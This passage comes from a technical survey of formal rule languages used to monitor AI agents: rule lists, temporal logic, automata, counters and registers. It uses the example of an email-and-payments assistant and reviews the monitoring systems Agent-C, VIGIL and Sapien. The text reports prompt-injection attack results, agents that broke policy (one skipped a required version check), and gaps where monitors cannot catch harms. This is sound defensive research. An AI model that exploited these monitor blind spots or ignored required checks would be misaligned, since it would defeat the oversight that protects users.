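Each rule takes the majority label of the examples it is the first to match. When the queue is empty, no list can be better than the best one found.

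Suppose there are 1,000 labelled actions, 100 of them harmful, and λ is 0.01. The empty list allows everything and scores 0.10. The list "if the payee is new, block; else allow" blocks 120 actions, of which 90 are harmful, so it has 30 false alarms and misses 10 harms. It scores 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The rule "if the amount exceeds 1,000 pounds, block" matches 110 actions, of which 60 are harmful. Any list that begins with this rule has at least 50 false alarms, so it scores at least 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. This is worse than 0.05, so CORELS can discard every such list, although the rule may still come later in another list.

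If several unfinished lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS also keeps only the best order. With 1,000 candidate conditions and up to ten rules per list, this alone cuts the maximum number of lists to examine from about 10³⁰ to under 3 × 10²⁴.

The other shortcut uses examples that have identical features but opposite labels. Every list must make some errors on these, such as the 30 errors on the 100 identical emails, so CORELS adds those errors to the lower bound. On the Florida data, CORELS ran out of memory without this shortcut, but with it found the best list within about a second and proved it was the best in about a minute.

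### Why a rare harm gets no rule

The penalty λ also sets a minimum size for the groups that rules can describe. Theorem 10 in the CORELS paper states that in any optimal list, each rule is the first to match at least a share λ of the training examples. In the proof, deleting a rule lowers the total penalty by λ and raises the error by at most the share of examples that the rule had handled. If that share were below λ, the shorter list would have a better score, so the original could not have been optimal.

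Theorem 11 is stricter and requires each rule in an optimal list to classify at least a share λ of all the examples *correctly*, because deleting a rule can introduce errors only on examples that the rule got right.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and a training set has 100,000 emails, 900 of which leak the payroll file. Suppose also that the vocabulary has a predicate that is true of exactly those 900. A rule using that predicate would lower the error by 0.009 but raise the penalty by 0.01, so the optimal list omits it and allows all 900 leaks. The objective excludes the rule even though the grammar can express the harm and the examples identify it perfectly. With a million emails, the same λ would exclude a rule for a harm that occurred 9,999 times.

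An optimal list can still block a rare harm along with a common one. If payroll leaks and ordinary spam both go to unknown addresses, a rule about unknown addresses may correctly classify enough emails to justify its penalty. The default could also block the rare harm, since the theorems don't apply to the default. But CORELS sets the default to the majority label among the cases no rule covers, and for most assistants that label will be "harmless".

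One remedy is a smaller λ, but the search then takes longer. Angelino and colleagues measured this on a set of New York police stops with 46 candidate conditions. With λ at 0.04, the search took 0.6 seconds and the best list had two rules. At 0.01, it took 70 seconds and the best list had three rules. At 0.0025, it took about 27 minutes and the best lists had between six and ten. The lists also varied more from one training sample to another when λ was smaller.

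The more common response is to give harmful examples more weight. Angelino and colleagues note that CORELS could do this, but they don't develop the idea and instead resample the training data. In a larger set of police stops, searches found weapons in only 3.3% of 325,800 cases. Resampling nearly doubled the training sets to 566,839 records, about the size they would reach if the weapon cases were repeated until they made up half the records.

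Giving leaks more weight works up to a point. If one email in 10,000 is a leak and λ is 0.01, each leak has to count about 101 times for leaks to reach 1% of the total weight. The list may then raise up to roughly a hundred false alarms for each additional leak it catches. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but someone has to choose it. If the data contain only ten real leaks, the weighting also magnifies any accidental feature that all ten share about a hundredfold.

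Weighting all harmful examples equally doesn't help the learner find a rule for a harm that is rare among harms. If resampling makes harmful emails half of the training set, and 1% of those emails are payroll leaks, then payroll leaks are 0.5% of the training set, which is still below a λ of 0.01. Someone could raise the weight of payroll leaks separately, but only if they already knew that payroll leaks were a category worth protecting against. Weighting also can't help with a harm that never occurs in the data.

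### An objective that rewards a rule for every class

Lakkaraju and colleagues address part of this problem directly. Their program chooses a decision set *R* from a collection *S* of candidate conditions, using *N* training examples, and maximises a weighted sum of seven scores:

- *f*₁ = |*S*| − the number of rules.
- *f*₂ = *L*|*S*| − the total number of conditions in the rules, where *L* is the length of the longest candidate.
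- *f*₃ = *N*|*S*|² − the total overlap between rules with the same verdict, where the overlap of two rules is the number of examples that match both.
- *f*₄ = *N*|*S*|² − the total overlap between rules with different verdicts.
- *f*₅ = the number of classes that have at least one rule.
- *f*₆ = *N*|*S*| − the number of wrong matches, added up over the rules.
- *f*₇ = the number of examples that at least one rule classifies correctly.

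Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method uses a local search whose result scores, on average, at least about two fifths of the maximum. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a set with no rules gets the maximum score on *f*₁ to *f*₄ and *f*₆, and will often exceed two fifths of the overall maximum unless *f*₅ or *f*₇ has a very large weight.

The score that matters for rare harms is *f*₅. In one experiment, the program learned to tell six diseases apart using the records of about 150,000 patients. Its decision set had rules for all six, while a competing method that learns rule lists produced no rule for either of the two rare blood cancers. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed *f*₅ from the objective, the decision set no longer had a rule for myelofibrosis, one of those two cancers.

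This protection depends on the labels. If reviewers mark each of the assistant's emails only as "safe" or "unsafe", one rule for safe emails and one that marks spam as unsafe earn full marks on *f*₅, even if no rule covers payroll leaks. To require a rule for payroll leaks, the reviewers would have to label them as a separate class. The program also considers only conditions that hold for at least 1% of the examples, or about 1,500 patients in the medical data. If a disease affects 200 people, any rule for it must match at least 1,300 people who don't have it.

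### Do simple models suffice?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the CORELS paper, has long argued that people give up little accuracy by insisting on models they can read. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) claims that very small models do about as well as complicated ones on most problems with tabular data and partly random outcomes. If this held for harms, limits on length and width would reduce accuracy very little.

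Good evidence supports the claim as she states it. On the Florida data, CORELS predicted whether people would face a new charge within two years with 66.5% accuracy, using three or four rules about age, sex and earlier offences. COMPAS, a commercial product whose questionnaire has more than 130 questions, reached 66.0%. Other learning methods, including random forests, did not differ from either by a statistically significant amount. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports a similar result for credit data, where a single decision tree matched the best complex models at about 72%. Simpler models sometimes score lower than complex ones. On the medical data, Lakkaraju and colleagues' decision set scored 61.2 on a standard measure of ranking quality, on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while a combination of 50 trees scored 64.2.

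Rudin's explanation starts from the *Rashomon set*, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* as all the models in a class whose average loss on the training data is within some margin θ of the best. If the set is large, it contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models. If every complicated model also has a simple one close to it, some of those neighbourhoods will contain a simple model, which is then nearly as accurate as the best. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisy data make the set a larger fraction of all the models under consideration, partly because of how people choose models for such data.

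So the argument depends on noise, and Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker without it. Her example of a problem without noise is recognising a chair in a photograph, where the same image always has the same right answer. The heater problem has no noise either. Ten rules with two conditions each can mention at most 20 switches. If there are 21 switches and every setting is equally common, the list leaves out at least one switch and is right exactly half the time, while a program that counts how many switches are on is always right.

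Many harms resemble the heater in this respect. The recipient and the file's contents determine whether an email is a leak, but the labels may look random to a learner whose vocabulary lacks the recipient. A short rule list and a huge neural network will then reach about the same accuracy, since neither can separate emails with identical descriptions. Their equal scores could mean that a simple grammar is enough or that both models lack the same information.

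The argument also depends on average loss. If we change the best model in the class so that it allows every payroll leak, its average error rises by at most *p*, the share of examples that are leaks. When *p* is no greater than θ, the altered model is still within the margin, although it misses every leak. A proof that some simple model lies within the margin therefore doesn't show that that model catches any leaks.

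Pellegrina and Vandin's method has the same limitation. It learns a rule list from a small random sample and guarantees, with high probability, that the list scores almost as well on the full data as the best list would. Even in the tightest setting they tested, the permitted gap is 0.00125, so a list could miss every case of a harm that affects one example in a thousand and still meet the guarantee.

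Accuracy can be misleading in the police data, because a rule that always predicts "no weapon" is right in 96.7% of the searches but finds no weapons. Angelino and colleagues therefore report the share of weapons that their lists would have found, which was at least 40% on average and more than half for some lists. Judging whether a short list is good enough for payroll leaks likewise requires the share of payroll leaks it catches, measured on enough cases. Even if a list catches all 30 leaks in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

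Rudin also argues that simple models help people find mistakes, a benefit that doesn't depend on average accuracy. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than a simple one, but power engineers could understand the simple model, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data. Someone who reads a list of ten rules can likewise notice that none of them mentions the payroll file, and write the missing rule by hand.

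## Operators for time, and harms of order, repetition and omission

Suppose the assistant needs the user's approval before it makes any transfers, and one approval covers the rest of the run. In one run, the user gives approval and the assistant then sends the plumber 400 pounds. In another, the assistant makes the same payment without asking. A predicate "approved" would separate the two transfers only if the current state still records the approval when the assistant makes the transfer. If the approval was just a message earlier in the run, every predicate about the present step has the same value for both transfers, so they are an indistinguishable pair for any rule about a single step.

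One remedy is to store the approval in the state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying such agents, gives the example "always, if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access data". Whether the agent is "authenticated" is a fact about the present that another part of the system must keep up to date. The other remedy is to let a rule refer to earlier and later steps.

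### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for single runs, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas combine predicates with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993), in *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic*, define it for finite runs. At step *i* of a run:

- *next p* is true if there is a step *i* + 1 and *p* is true there.
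- *eventually p* is true if *p* is true at step *i* or some later step.
- *always p* is true if *p* is true at step *i* and every later step.
- *p until q* is true if *q* is true at some step *j*, either *i* or later, and *p* is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. The operators *previous*, *once* and *since* are the mirror images of *next*, *eventually* and *until*, so *once p* means that *p* is true now or was true at some earlier step. With → for "if ... then", the user's requirement is

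always (transfer → once approved).

Much of the theory concerns infinite runs, because it grew out of work on programs that never stop, such as operating systems. The same definitions apply to finite runs, but some formulas change their meaning. For example, "always eventually *p*" means that *p* is true infinitely often on an infinite run, but only that *p* is true at the last step of a finite one.

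The past operators add no expressive power to full LTL. The logician Hans Kamp showed that LTL can express exactly what first-order logic can express about a run with phrases such as "for every step", "there is a step" and "earlier than". First-order logic can also define *once* and *since*, so every formula that uses them has an equivalent without them. But the past operators do add expressive power to smaller fragments of LTL.

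### Order

The simplest fragment puts "always" in front of a condition on a single step, as in "always (not transfer)". Whether a run satisfies such a rule depends only on which kinds of step it contains. A run in which the user approves and the assistant then transfers contains the same kinds of step as one in which the transfer comes first. The two runs are therefore an indistinguishable pair, even if the grammar can join several "always" rules with "and", "or" and "not".

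The operator *once* separates them, as in the formula above, but *eventually* can also express order. "Eventually (read the payroll file and eventually email an outsider)" describes a possible leak. It is false of a run in which the assistant sends its only email to an outsider before it opens the file.

If a grammar includes *next* and doesn't limit the size of formulas, a single pair of runs can't show that the grammar is unable to express a harm. A formula can describe a finite run step by step to its end, so some formula separates any two runs that differ in their predicates. The proof needs a pair for every number *n*, such that all formulas with at most *n* operators give the same result on both runs. Any rule that expressed the harm would have some fixed number of operators, so it couldn't separate the two runs in the pair for that number.

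Such pairs show that *next*, *eventually* and *always* can't express the user's requirement without past operators. Suppose a long run begins with a pause and an approval, then continues with alternating transfers and approvals, separated by long pauses. A second run is the same except for an extra pause and transfer at the front, so its first transfer has no approval before it. But *next* and *eventually* only look forward, and a formula that is short compared with the pauses and the number of repetitions is either true of both runs or false of both. The formula "(not approved) until transfer" describes the harm directly. This may be why rule languages for agents usually have some version of "before".

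### Approvals that the user withdraws

Suppose the user can withdraw an approval. A transfer is now harmful if she has withdrawn her approval and not renewed it. With *since*, the requirement is

always (transfer → (not withdrawn since approved)).

The fragment that has *next*, *previous*, *eventually* and *once*, but neither *until* nor *since*, cannot express this harm. Suppose a long run repeats the same cycle many times: the user approves, the assistant transfers, and the user withdraws her approval, with long pauses between these steps. Every transfer is fine. If we delete one approval from the middle of the run, along with the pause after it, the next transfer is harmful because the user's last action was to withdraw her approval. But every short stretch of the new run also occurs in the old one, with plenty of approvals, transfers and withdrawals before and after it. Any given formula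 in the fragment therefore has the same truth value on both runs if the pauses are long enough and there are enough cycles.

Cohen and colleagues give an exact algebraic test for whether LTL can express a set of finite runs using only *next* and *eventually*. The test takes polynomial time on a finite automaton, so a designer can check whether a requirement needs *until*.

Even a grammar that includes *until* can't express some harms if it limits how deeply formulas can nest the operator. Etessami and Wilke prove that for every *k*, some property can be expressed with *k* + 1 nested *until* operators but not with *k*. Limiting nesting therefore has an effect similar to limiting width in rule lists.

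### Repetition

Some designers leave the *next* operator out of LTL because a rule about "the next step" would mean one thing if a robot logs its position ten times a second and another if it logs once a second. Repeating a step several times in a row doesn't change whether a formula without *next* holds, a property called *stutter invariance*.

This is a problem if the harm is a repetition. In one run the assistant reads an invoice and pays it. In another, it reads the invoice and pays it twice in a row. If the two payments have the same predicate values, no formula without *next* can separate these runs, but "eventually (transfer and next transfer)" can. If the assistant reads another email between the two payments, *next* is unnecessary, because a formula can say that a transfer comes first, then a step that isn't a transfer, then a transfer.

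*Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997) proves that if an LTL formula can't be rewritten without *next*, there are two runs that differ only in how many times in a row identical steps repeat, and the formula is true of one and false of the other.

### Every second step

Full LTL still can't express everything a simple machine can check. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) gives the example "*p* is true at every even moment", where *p* may be true or false at the odd ones. A requirement that a program check some condition every second step has this form.

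An obvious formula, "*p* is true now, *p* is always followed by not-*p*, and not-*p* is always followed by *p*", requires *p* to be false at the odd moments, so it wrongly rejects a run in which *p* is always true.

To prove that every other attempt fails too, let *R*(*i*) be the infinite run in which *p* is true for *i* steps, false for one step, and true forever after. Wolper shows that a formula with *n* uses of *next* has the same truth value on *R*(*i*) for every *i* greater than *n*. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

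1. The predicate *p* is true at the first step of all these runs.
2. If two formulas have values that don't depend on *i*, then joining them with "and" or "or", or negating one, gives another such formula.
3. For *next f*, the first step uses up one *p*, so the question is whether *f* is true of *R*(*i* − 1). Since *f* has only *n* − 1 uses of *next*, and *i* − 1 is greater than *n* − 1, the answer doesn't depend on *i*.
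4. For *always f*, *f* has to be true of *R*(*i*), *R*(*i* − 1) and so on down. It has the same value on all of these until the count reaches *n* + 1. From there on, the remaining checks are the same for every *i*.
5. For *f until g*, the same argument applies to both *f* and *g*.

If moments are numbered from 0, *p* is false in *R*(*i*) only at moment *i*, so *R*(*i*) meets the requirement when *i* is odd and violates it when *i* is even. For any two consecutive values of *i* greater than *n*, one run therefore meets the requirement and the other violates it, but a formula with *n* uses of *next* is either true of both runs or false of both.

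The assistant could cause a harm of this kind. Suppose one command toggles its audit log on and off. The log starts on, and a transfer is harmful if the log is off, so a transfer is harmful after seven uses of the command but not after eight. Wolper's argument also applies to runs that use the command *i* times and then make a transfer, so no LTL formula over these steps expresses the harm. A predicate for "the log is on" would solve the problem, as a predicate for "the heater is on" did for the switches.

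### Finite automata

A *finite automaton* can check the audit log without that predicate. It is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a run one step at a time and moves between states according to a table. Here it needs one state for "log on", one for "log off", and a third that it enters permanently if a transfer happens while the log is off. The sets of finite runs that such machines can recognise are the *regular languages*, which regular expressions also describe.

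Cohen and colleagues explain which regular languages LTL can express on finite runs. LTL can express a language exactly when, after any block of steps has been repeated enough times in a run, one more repetition never changes the verdict, whatever comes before and after the block. The audit log fails this test because one more use of the command can change the verdict, however many came before. An algorithm can run this test on any given automaton.

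Wolper closes the gap by adding an operator to LTL for every grammar of a simple kind, which gives the logic the power of regular expressions. Checking whether some run satisfies a formula stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that LTL and reward machines, which attach rewards to the moves of an automaton, can each express tasks that the other cannot.

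At least one current system for agents, *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses regular expressions directly. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. The policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, so "read inbox, then send email" blocks an email until the agent has read the inbox. Similarly, "(toggle . toggle)\* . transfer" permits a transfer only after an even number of toggles. The policy language can also store the results of earlier calls and compare later ones with them, which takes it beyond regular languages.

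To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office tasks, the policies blocked 93% to 95%, depending on the model that wrote them, while lists of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. On 212 attacks against longer tasks, the policies blocked 65% and the lists blocked 32%. The policies also restrict the arguments of calls, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from restricting their order.

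### Harms of omission

Suppose a supplier's bank details change and the assistant never warns the user. No single step of this run is wrong. The requirement is

always (details changed → eventually warned),

and at any point before the run ends, the warning could still come.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions for this difference in 1985. A requirement is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "No transfer without earlier approval" is a safety property because nothing that happens after an unapproved transfer can undo the violation. A requirement is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it, as with the requirement to warn the user.

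Some requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. In Wolper's paper, the basic *until* is a weak one, which is also true if *q* never happens and *p* is true forever. The stronger *until* defined above is equivalent to the weak *until*, which is a safety property, together with "eventually *q*", which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single runs can be split in this way.

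A missing warning is evident once a finite run has ended, but a monitor that blocks bad actions has to decide during the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore divides its rules for agents into two groups. It enforces a rule before each tool call if an unfinished run can definitely break that rule. A rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" can be checked only after the run has ended, when the result can lower the agent's score or serve as a training signal but can't prevent the omission.

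Tiffany and colleagues accept a similar limit. They say their system provides safety "but not liveness", because a malicious email can persuade the agent to give up without causing a forbidden call.

An omission sometimes matters only because of what the assistant does next. If the danger is that the assistant will pay a fraudulent supplier, the user can require "no transfer to this supplier until the assistant has warned me", using the weak *until*. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the transfer. But if the danger is that the user will pay the supplier herself, the monitor has no later action by the assistant to block.

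### What a deadline leaves out

A deadline also turns the omission into a safety property. Suppose the assistant must warn the user within five steps of the change. If five steps pass without a warning, no continuation can repair the run. LTL can express the deadline with nested *next* operators, which require the warning at the next step, or the one after that, and so on up to the fifth.

The new requirement isn't equivalent to the old one, because a run whose first warning comes at the sixth step satisfies "eventually" but violates the deadline. A longer deadline would still exclude some runs that satisfy "eventually". Someone also has to choose the number of steps, and a warning after five may be too late if the user pays the supplier at the third.

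A deadline in steps also never expires if the assistant stops acting. A deadline in hours would expire, but the monitor would then need a clock and a timestamped log. A monitor that can only block calls can't write the warning itself. At the fifth step it can block everything except a warning, but the assistant may then do nothing.

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a rule language called Agent-C. It has five kinds of statement, which "and", "or" and "not" can combine:

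- *Forall*: every call to a tool meets a condition.
- *Exists*: some call to a tool meets a condition.
- *Before*: every call to one tool that meets a condition has an earlier matching call to another tool.
- *After*: every such call has a later matching call to another tool.
- *Seq*: the run contains a call to one tool and, later, a matching call to another.

The conditions can compare the arguments of the two calls, and can also use the output of an earlier call and facts from the tools' databases. One rule for a shop's customer-service agent allows it to read an order only if it has already looked up a user by email address and that user owns the order. A rule about the second call alone couldn't require this unless the state recorded the lookup.

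In Kamath and colleagues' language, *Seq* requires its second call to come strictly later than its first, so "Seq(transfer, transfer)" is true of a run with two transfers and false of a run with one. The language can therefore express repetition that LTL without *next* cannot, although Kamath and colleagues describe it as free of *next* because no statement can pick out the immediately following step.

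Order among three calls is harder to express, because each statement relates only two. The paper suggests expressing "authenticate, then confirm, then refund" by joining three *Seq* statements, one for each pair. But if no data ties the calls together, the run "confirm, authenticate, refund, confirm" satisfies all three statements, because each pair occurs in the right order at some point, even though no confirmation comes between authentication and the refund.

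Withdrawn approvals raise the same difficulty. Compare these two runs:

1. approve, withdraw, approve, transfer, withdraw, approve
2. approve, withdraw, transfer, withdraw, approve

Only the second run has a transfer without a current approval. If repeated calls have identical arguments, outputs and database facts, all five kinds of statement have the same values on both runs, so the runs are an indistinguishable pair. The designer could add a database fact for "an approval is in force", which again moves the problem from the grammar to the vocabulary.

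When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the run so far, with the new call added, could still satisfy the rules. If not, the system rejects the call and has the model generate another. An *After* rule on its own never blocks a call, because the required call could still come later. When the agent tries to finish, the system checks the whole run and marks the ending as an error if a required call is missing. The paper's guarantee covers runs that end without this error.

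The tests used customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, every model followed the encoded policies in every run, as expected, since the system rejects any call that breaks them. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the ordinary shop tasks within the policies with Agent-C, compared with 76.5% without it. In 17 shop tasks where the user pursued a forbidden goal, the model carried out the harmful task 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

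Agent-C's results against AgentSpec, an earlier rule system for agents, were more mixed. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed 53% of the shop tasks and AgentSpec 37%, but AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks, 39% to 36%. Some of the policies also don't need time operators. For example, the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card depends on a database fact about the current call.

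### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules in ordinary language, such as "validate the archive before deleting the source". A language model translates these rules into a formal language, and a solver then checks the agent's run against them.

A VIGIL rule first describes kinds of event by their action, arguments, output and success or failure. It then relates them in one of six forms:

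- *Absence*: the event never happens.
- *Precedence*: the event happens only after another.
- *Response*: another event follows it at some later point.
- *Bounded response*: another event follows within a fixed number of events.
- *Resolution*: by the end of the run, another event has settled the matter, and only the latest occurrence counts.
- *Until*: after a trigger, a bad event is forbidden until a resolving event.

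A variable can tie two events to the same value, so that validating one file doesn't permit deleting another. If none of the forms fits, a rule can combine "at some earlier point" and "at some later point" in any way within "always".

An *until* rule can forbid transfers after a withdrawal until there is a new approval, which Agent-C's pairs of calls cannot express. Bounded response expresses the deadline from the previous example. Without a deadline, a response rule can't be judged until the run ends, as in AgentLTL. Neither VIGIL nor Agent-C can express the audit-log harm if the commands carry no distinguishing data, because both translate their rules into first-order statements about the order of events, and such statements are no more expressive than LTL.

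Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule in a skill's documentation. AgentSpec and Progent were the two systems that judge one proposed action at a time. Progent gives each tool a list of permitted calls.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |

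The choice of runs favours VIGIL, because Li and colleagues looked for violations that a recorded run could reveal. They also translated the policies into the other systems' languages themselves. The systems' scores were much closer on AgentDojo and on a benchmark of household robots, where a single action usually reveals the violation. On the robot benchmark, VIGIL's F1 score was 96.3% and AgentSpec's was 96.0%. This is roughly what one would expect if time operators help mainly with harms that depend on time.

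The vocabulary also affected how many violations the system found. Removing the component that extracts the arguments of commands and scripts reduced the share found from 96% to 64%. One violation the full system missed was a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file without checking the archive first. Both actions happened inside a single recorded step, so no rule about the order of steps could apply to them.

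The researchers also ran skills from companies and public collections. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, 34 of them for real violations. In one, instructions from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was older than a certain version. The agent checked the version, didn't get the required result, and carried on. A precedence rule catches this, even though each later command looks normal on its own.

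### Rules about the past need a record of it

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules with past operators on existing collections of agent runs. Each of its five general rules requires an earlier approval for a risky kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. But none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs it examined contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn to approve anything.

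The condition "once approved" is therefore always false, and the rules reduce to "no risky actions". They flagged 70% of the successful attacks and 29% of the harmless runs. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, a list of keywords would have given the same results.

A rule about something the runs do record worked better. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced "no transfers" with "no transfers to a payee who hasn't appeared in earlier account data". False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of the harmless runs, while the share of attacks detected fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

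None of the three attack collections they studied records the time of each step, so they wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, the same data export was acceptable 12 hours after the user consented but a violation 48 hours after.

τ-bench, the source of the customer-service tasks used to test Agent-C, does contain approvals. Its policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a rule about approval would catch.

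## Counting and stored values, and harms that accumulate

Suppose the user limits the assistant to 1,000 pounds of transfers a day, and it pays seventeen ordinary bills of 60 pounds each in one morning. The seventeenth payment brings the total to 1,020 pounds and breaks the limit, although the payment itself is no different from the first. The two are indistinguishable to any rule that describes only the current transfer. A lower limit on each transfer doesn't help, because smaller payments can also add up to more than 1,000 pounds.

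*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example of each kind of limit. One rule denies a transfer of more than 10 credits. The other denies a transfer if its amount, added to what the team has spent in the last 24 hours, exceeds the team's budget. The second rule needs the team's 24-hour total. As with approvals, a designer can store this total in the state or use a grammar that computes it from the run.

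### A state for every total

A finite automaton can check the daily limit if it has a state for every total. With amounts in whole pounds, it needs 1,001 states for the totals from 0 to 1,000 and one more for "over the limit".

No smaller automaton is enough. Suppose one were in the same state after totals of 300 and 500 pounds. A further transfer of 600 pounds would be acceptable in the first case and harmful in the second, but the automaton would classify both the same way. The same argument works for any two totals *a* and *b* within the limit, with *a* less than *b*, because a further transfer of 1,000 − *a* pounds is acceptable after *a* but harmful after *b*.

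LTL can express the limit too, because the day's total never falls and further transfers can't repair a violation. But the formula or automaton may be enormous, even for a rule that a person can state with one number. If the same limit applies separately to each of ten recipients, the automaton has to distinguish 1,001¹⁰ combinations of totals, about 10³⁰.

### Refunds that outnumber purchases

Now suppose the assistant also runs the user's online shop, and a run is harmful if at any point it contains more refunds than purchases. There is no limit on the number of either. No finite automaton can check this, as a *pumping argument* shows. Suppose an automaton with *n* states could do it:

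1. Give it *n* purchases in a row. Counting the start, it passes through *n* + 1 positions but has only *n* states, so it must be in the same state after *i* purchases and after *j* purchases, for some *i* less than *j*.
2. The purchases between those two points form a loop. If we cut them out, the automaton still finishes the purchases in the same state.
3. Now add *n* refunds to both versions. The original run has *n* purchases and *n* refunds, which is harmless. The shortened run has fewer than *n* purchases and *n* refunds, which is harmful.
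4. The automaton reads the same refunds from the same state, so it gives both runs the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.

The name comes from "pumping" the run by repeating the loop, which is also possible. As in the proofs about *next*, one pair of runs is not enough, so the argument gives a pair for every number of states. The argument also rules out LTL and regular expressions over these steps, since neither can express a property of finite runs that finite automata can't check.

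If the shop never has more than 500 purchases without a matching refund, an automaton with 502 states is enough. Without that guarantee, a designer could still use the same automaton by having it ignore any purchase that would take its count above 500. It would never permit an excess refund, but after 600 sales it would block the 501st refund in a row, even though that refund is legitimate.

A *counter* solves this problem. It goes up by one at each purchase and down by one at each refund, and the rule blocks a refund when the counter is at zero. *A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) uses the equivalent example of a server that must never grant more requests than it has received. The counters in the paper's basic model can't go down, so the monitor counts requests and grants separately and checks whether the two numbers are equal.

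They prove that in this model each additional counter lets monitors check something new. To check that deliveries never outnumber orders and refunds never outnumber deliveries, a monitor needs three counters. Two counters are enough for any computation if a machine can take any number of steps, but these monitors can carry out only a limited number of instructions between one event and the next.

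### Stored values

To enforce the rule "pay only the amount on an invoice you have actually read", the monitor needs a *register*, which stores a value and compares it with a later one. When the assistant reads an invoice for 400 pounds, the monitor stores 400 and then permits a transfer only if the amount matches. Counters don't help with this rule. The amount could be any number, and a predicate such as "the amount exceeds 1,000 pounds" can't establish that two amounts are equal.

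Some rule languages for agents already work this way. A policy in *Trident* (2026) is a finite automaton over tool calls, with registers. In one example, a register stores the sender of an email, and the policy allows a reply only to that person. Tiffany and colleagues' language can similarly restrict a refund to a sender and an amount that appear in the transactions the agent has read.

A monitor with a fixed number of registers can run out of them. Suppose a monitor has five registers and can only test whether two values are equal. The assistant reads six invoices for different amounts, so at least one amount, say 85 pounds, is in no register. If 86 pounds is on no invoice and in no register, the monitor can't distinguish a legitimate payment of 85 pounds from a forbidden one of 86.

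Temporal logics can also include registers. *Safety alternating automata on data words* (2008) gives the condition "every *b* is preceded by an *a* with the same datum", which has the same form as the invoice rule. LTL with one register and only future operators can't express this condition. Adding the past operator *once* makes one register enough, because the formula can store the payment amount and check for an earlier invoice with that amount. Past operators therefore add expressive power here, although they add none to full LTL over ordinary predicates. A monitor that checks this formula during the run still has to remember all the earlier amounts.

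### A separate total for each recipient

A table can grow as new values appear. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), whose running example is also an assistant for email and payments, uses such a table to limit how much the assistant can send to any recipient in a day. The table has a counter for each pair of recipient and day. The monitor allows a transfer if the counter plus the proposed amount is within the cap, then adds the amount to the counter. Each day gets new counters that start at zero, so the monitor never has to reset the old ones. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since the assistant could otherwise get a new allowance by giving the wrong date.

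A table also solves the invoice problem if it marks each combination of invoice number and amount that the assistant has read. It can replace the refund counter too. If every refund names an order, the monitor can block any refund whose order doesn't exist or has already been refunded. Refunds then can't outnumber purchases, and no rule has to compare two totals. Adding order numbers to the vocabulary removes the need for a counter that can go down.

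Which total a rule caps determines which accumulated harms it catches. A cap of 1,000 pounds per recipient lets the assistant send 1,000 pounds to each of fifty accounts, even if they all belong to the same fraudster. A cap per calendar day permits 1,000 pounds just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit like the one in Peng and Wu's example would catch the second transfer, but the monitor has to store the time and amount of each recent transfer so that it can subtract the transfer from the total after 24 hours.

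Companies already write rules of this kind for their spending on AI. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and the language models they use. Each rule names a group of models, a period and a threshold. In one example, a user receives an email at 90% of a monthly allowance and is blocked from further use at 100%.

Such a rule can still fail if the total is wrong when the monitor checks it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that the number of tokens a model call uses is known only after the call, so a ceiling on cost is approximate.

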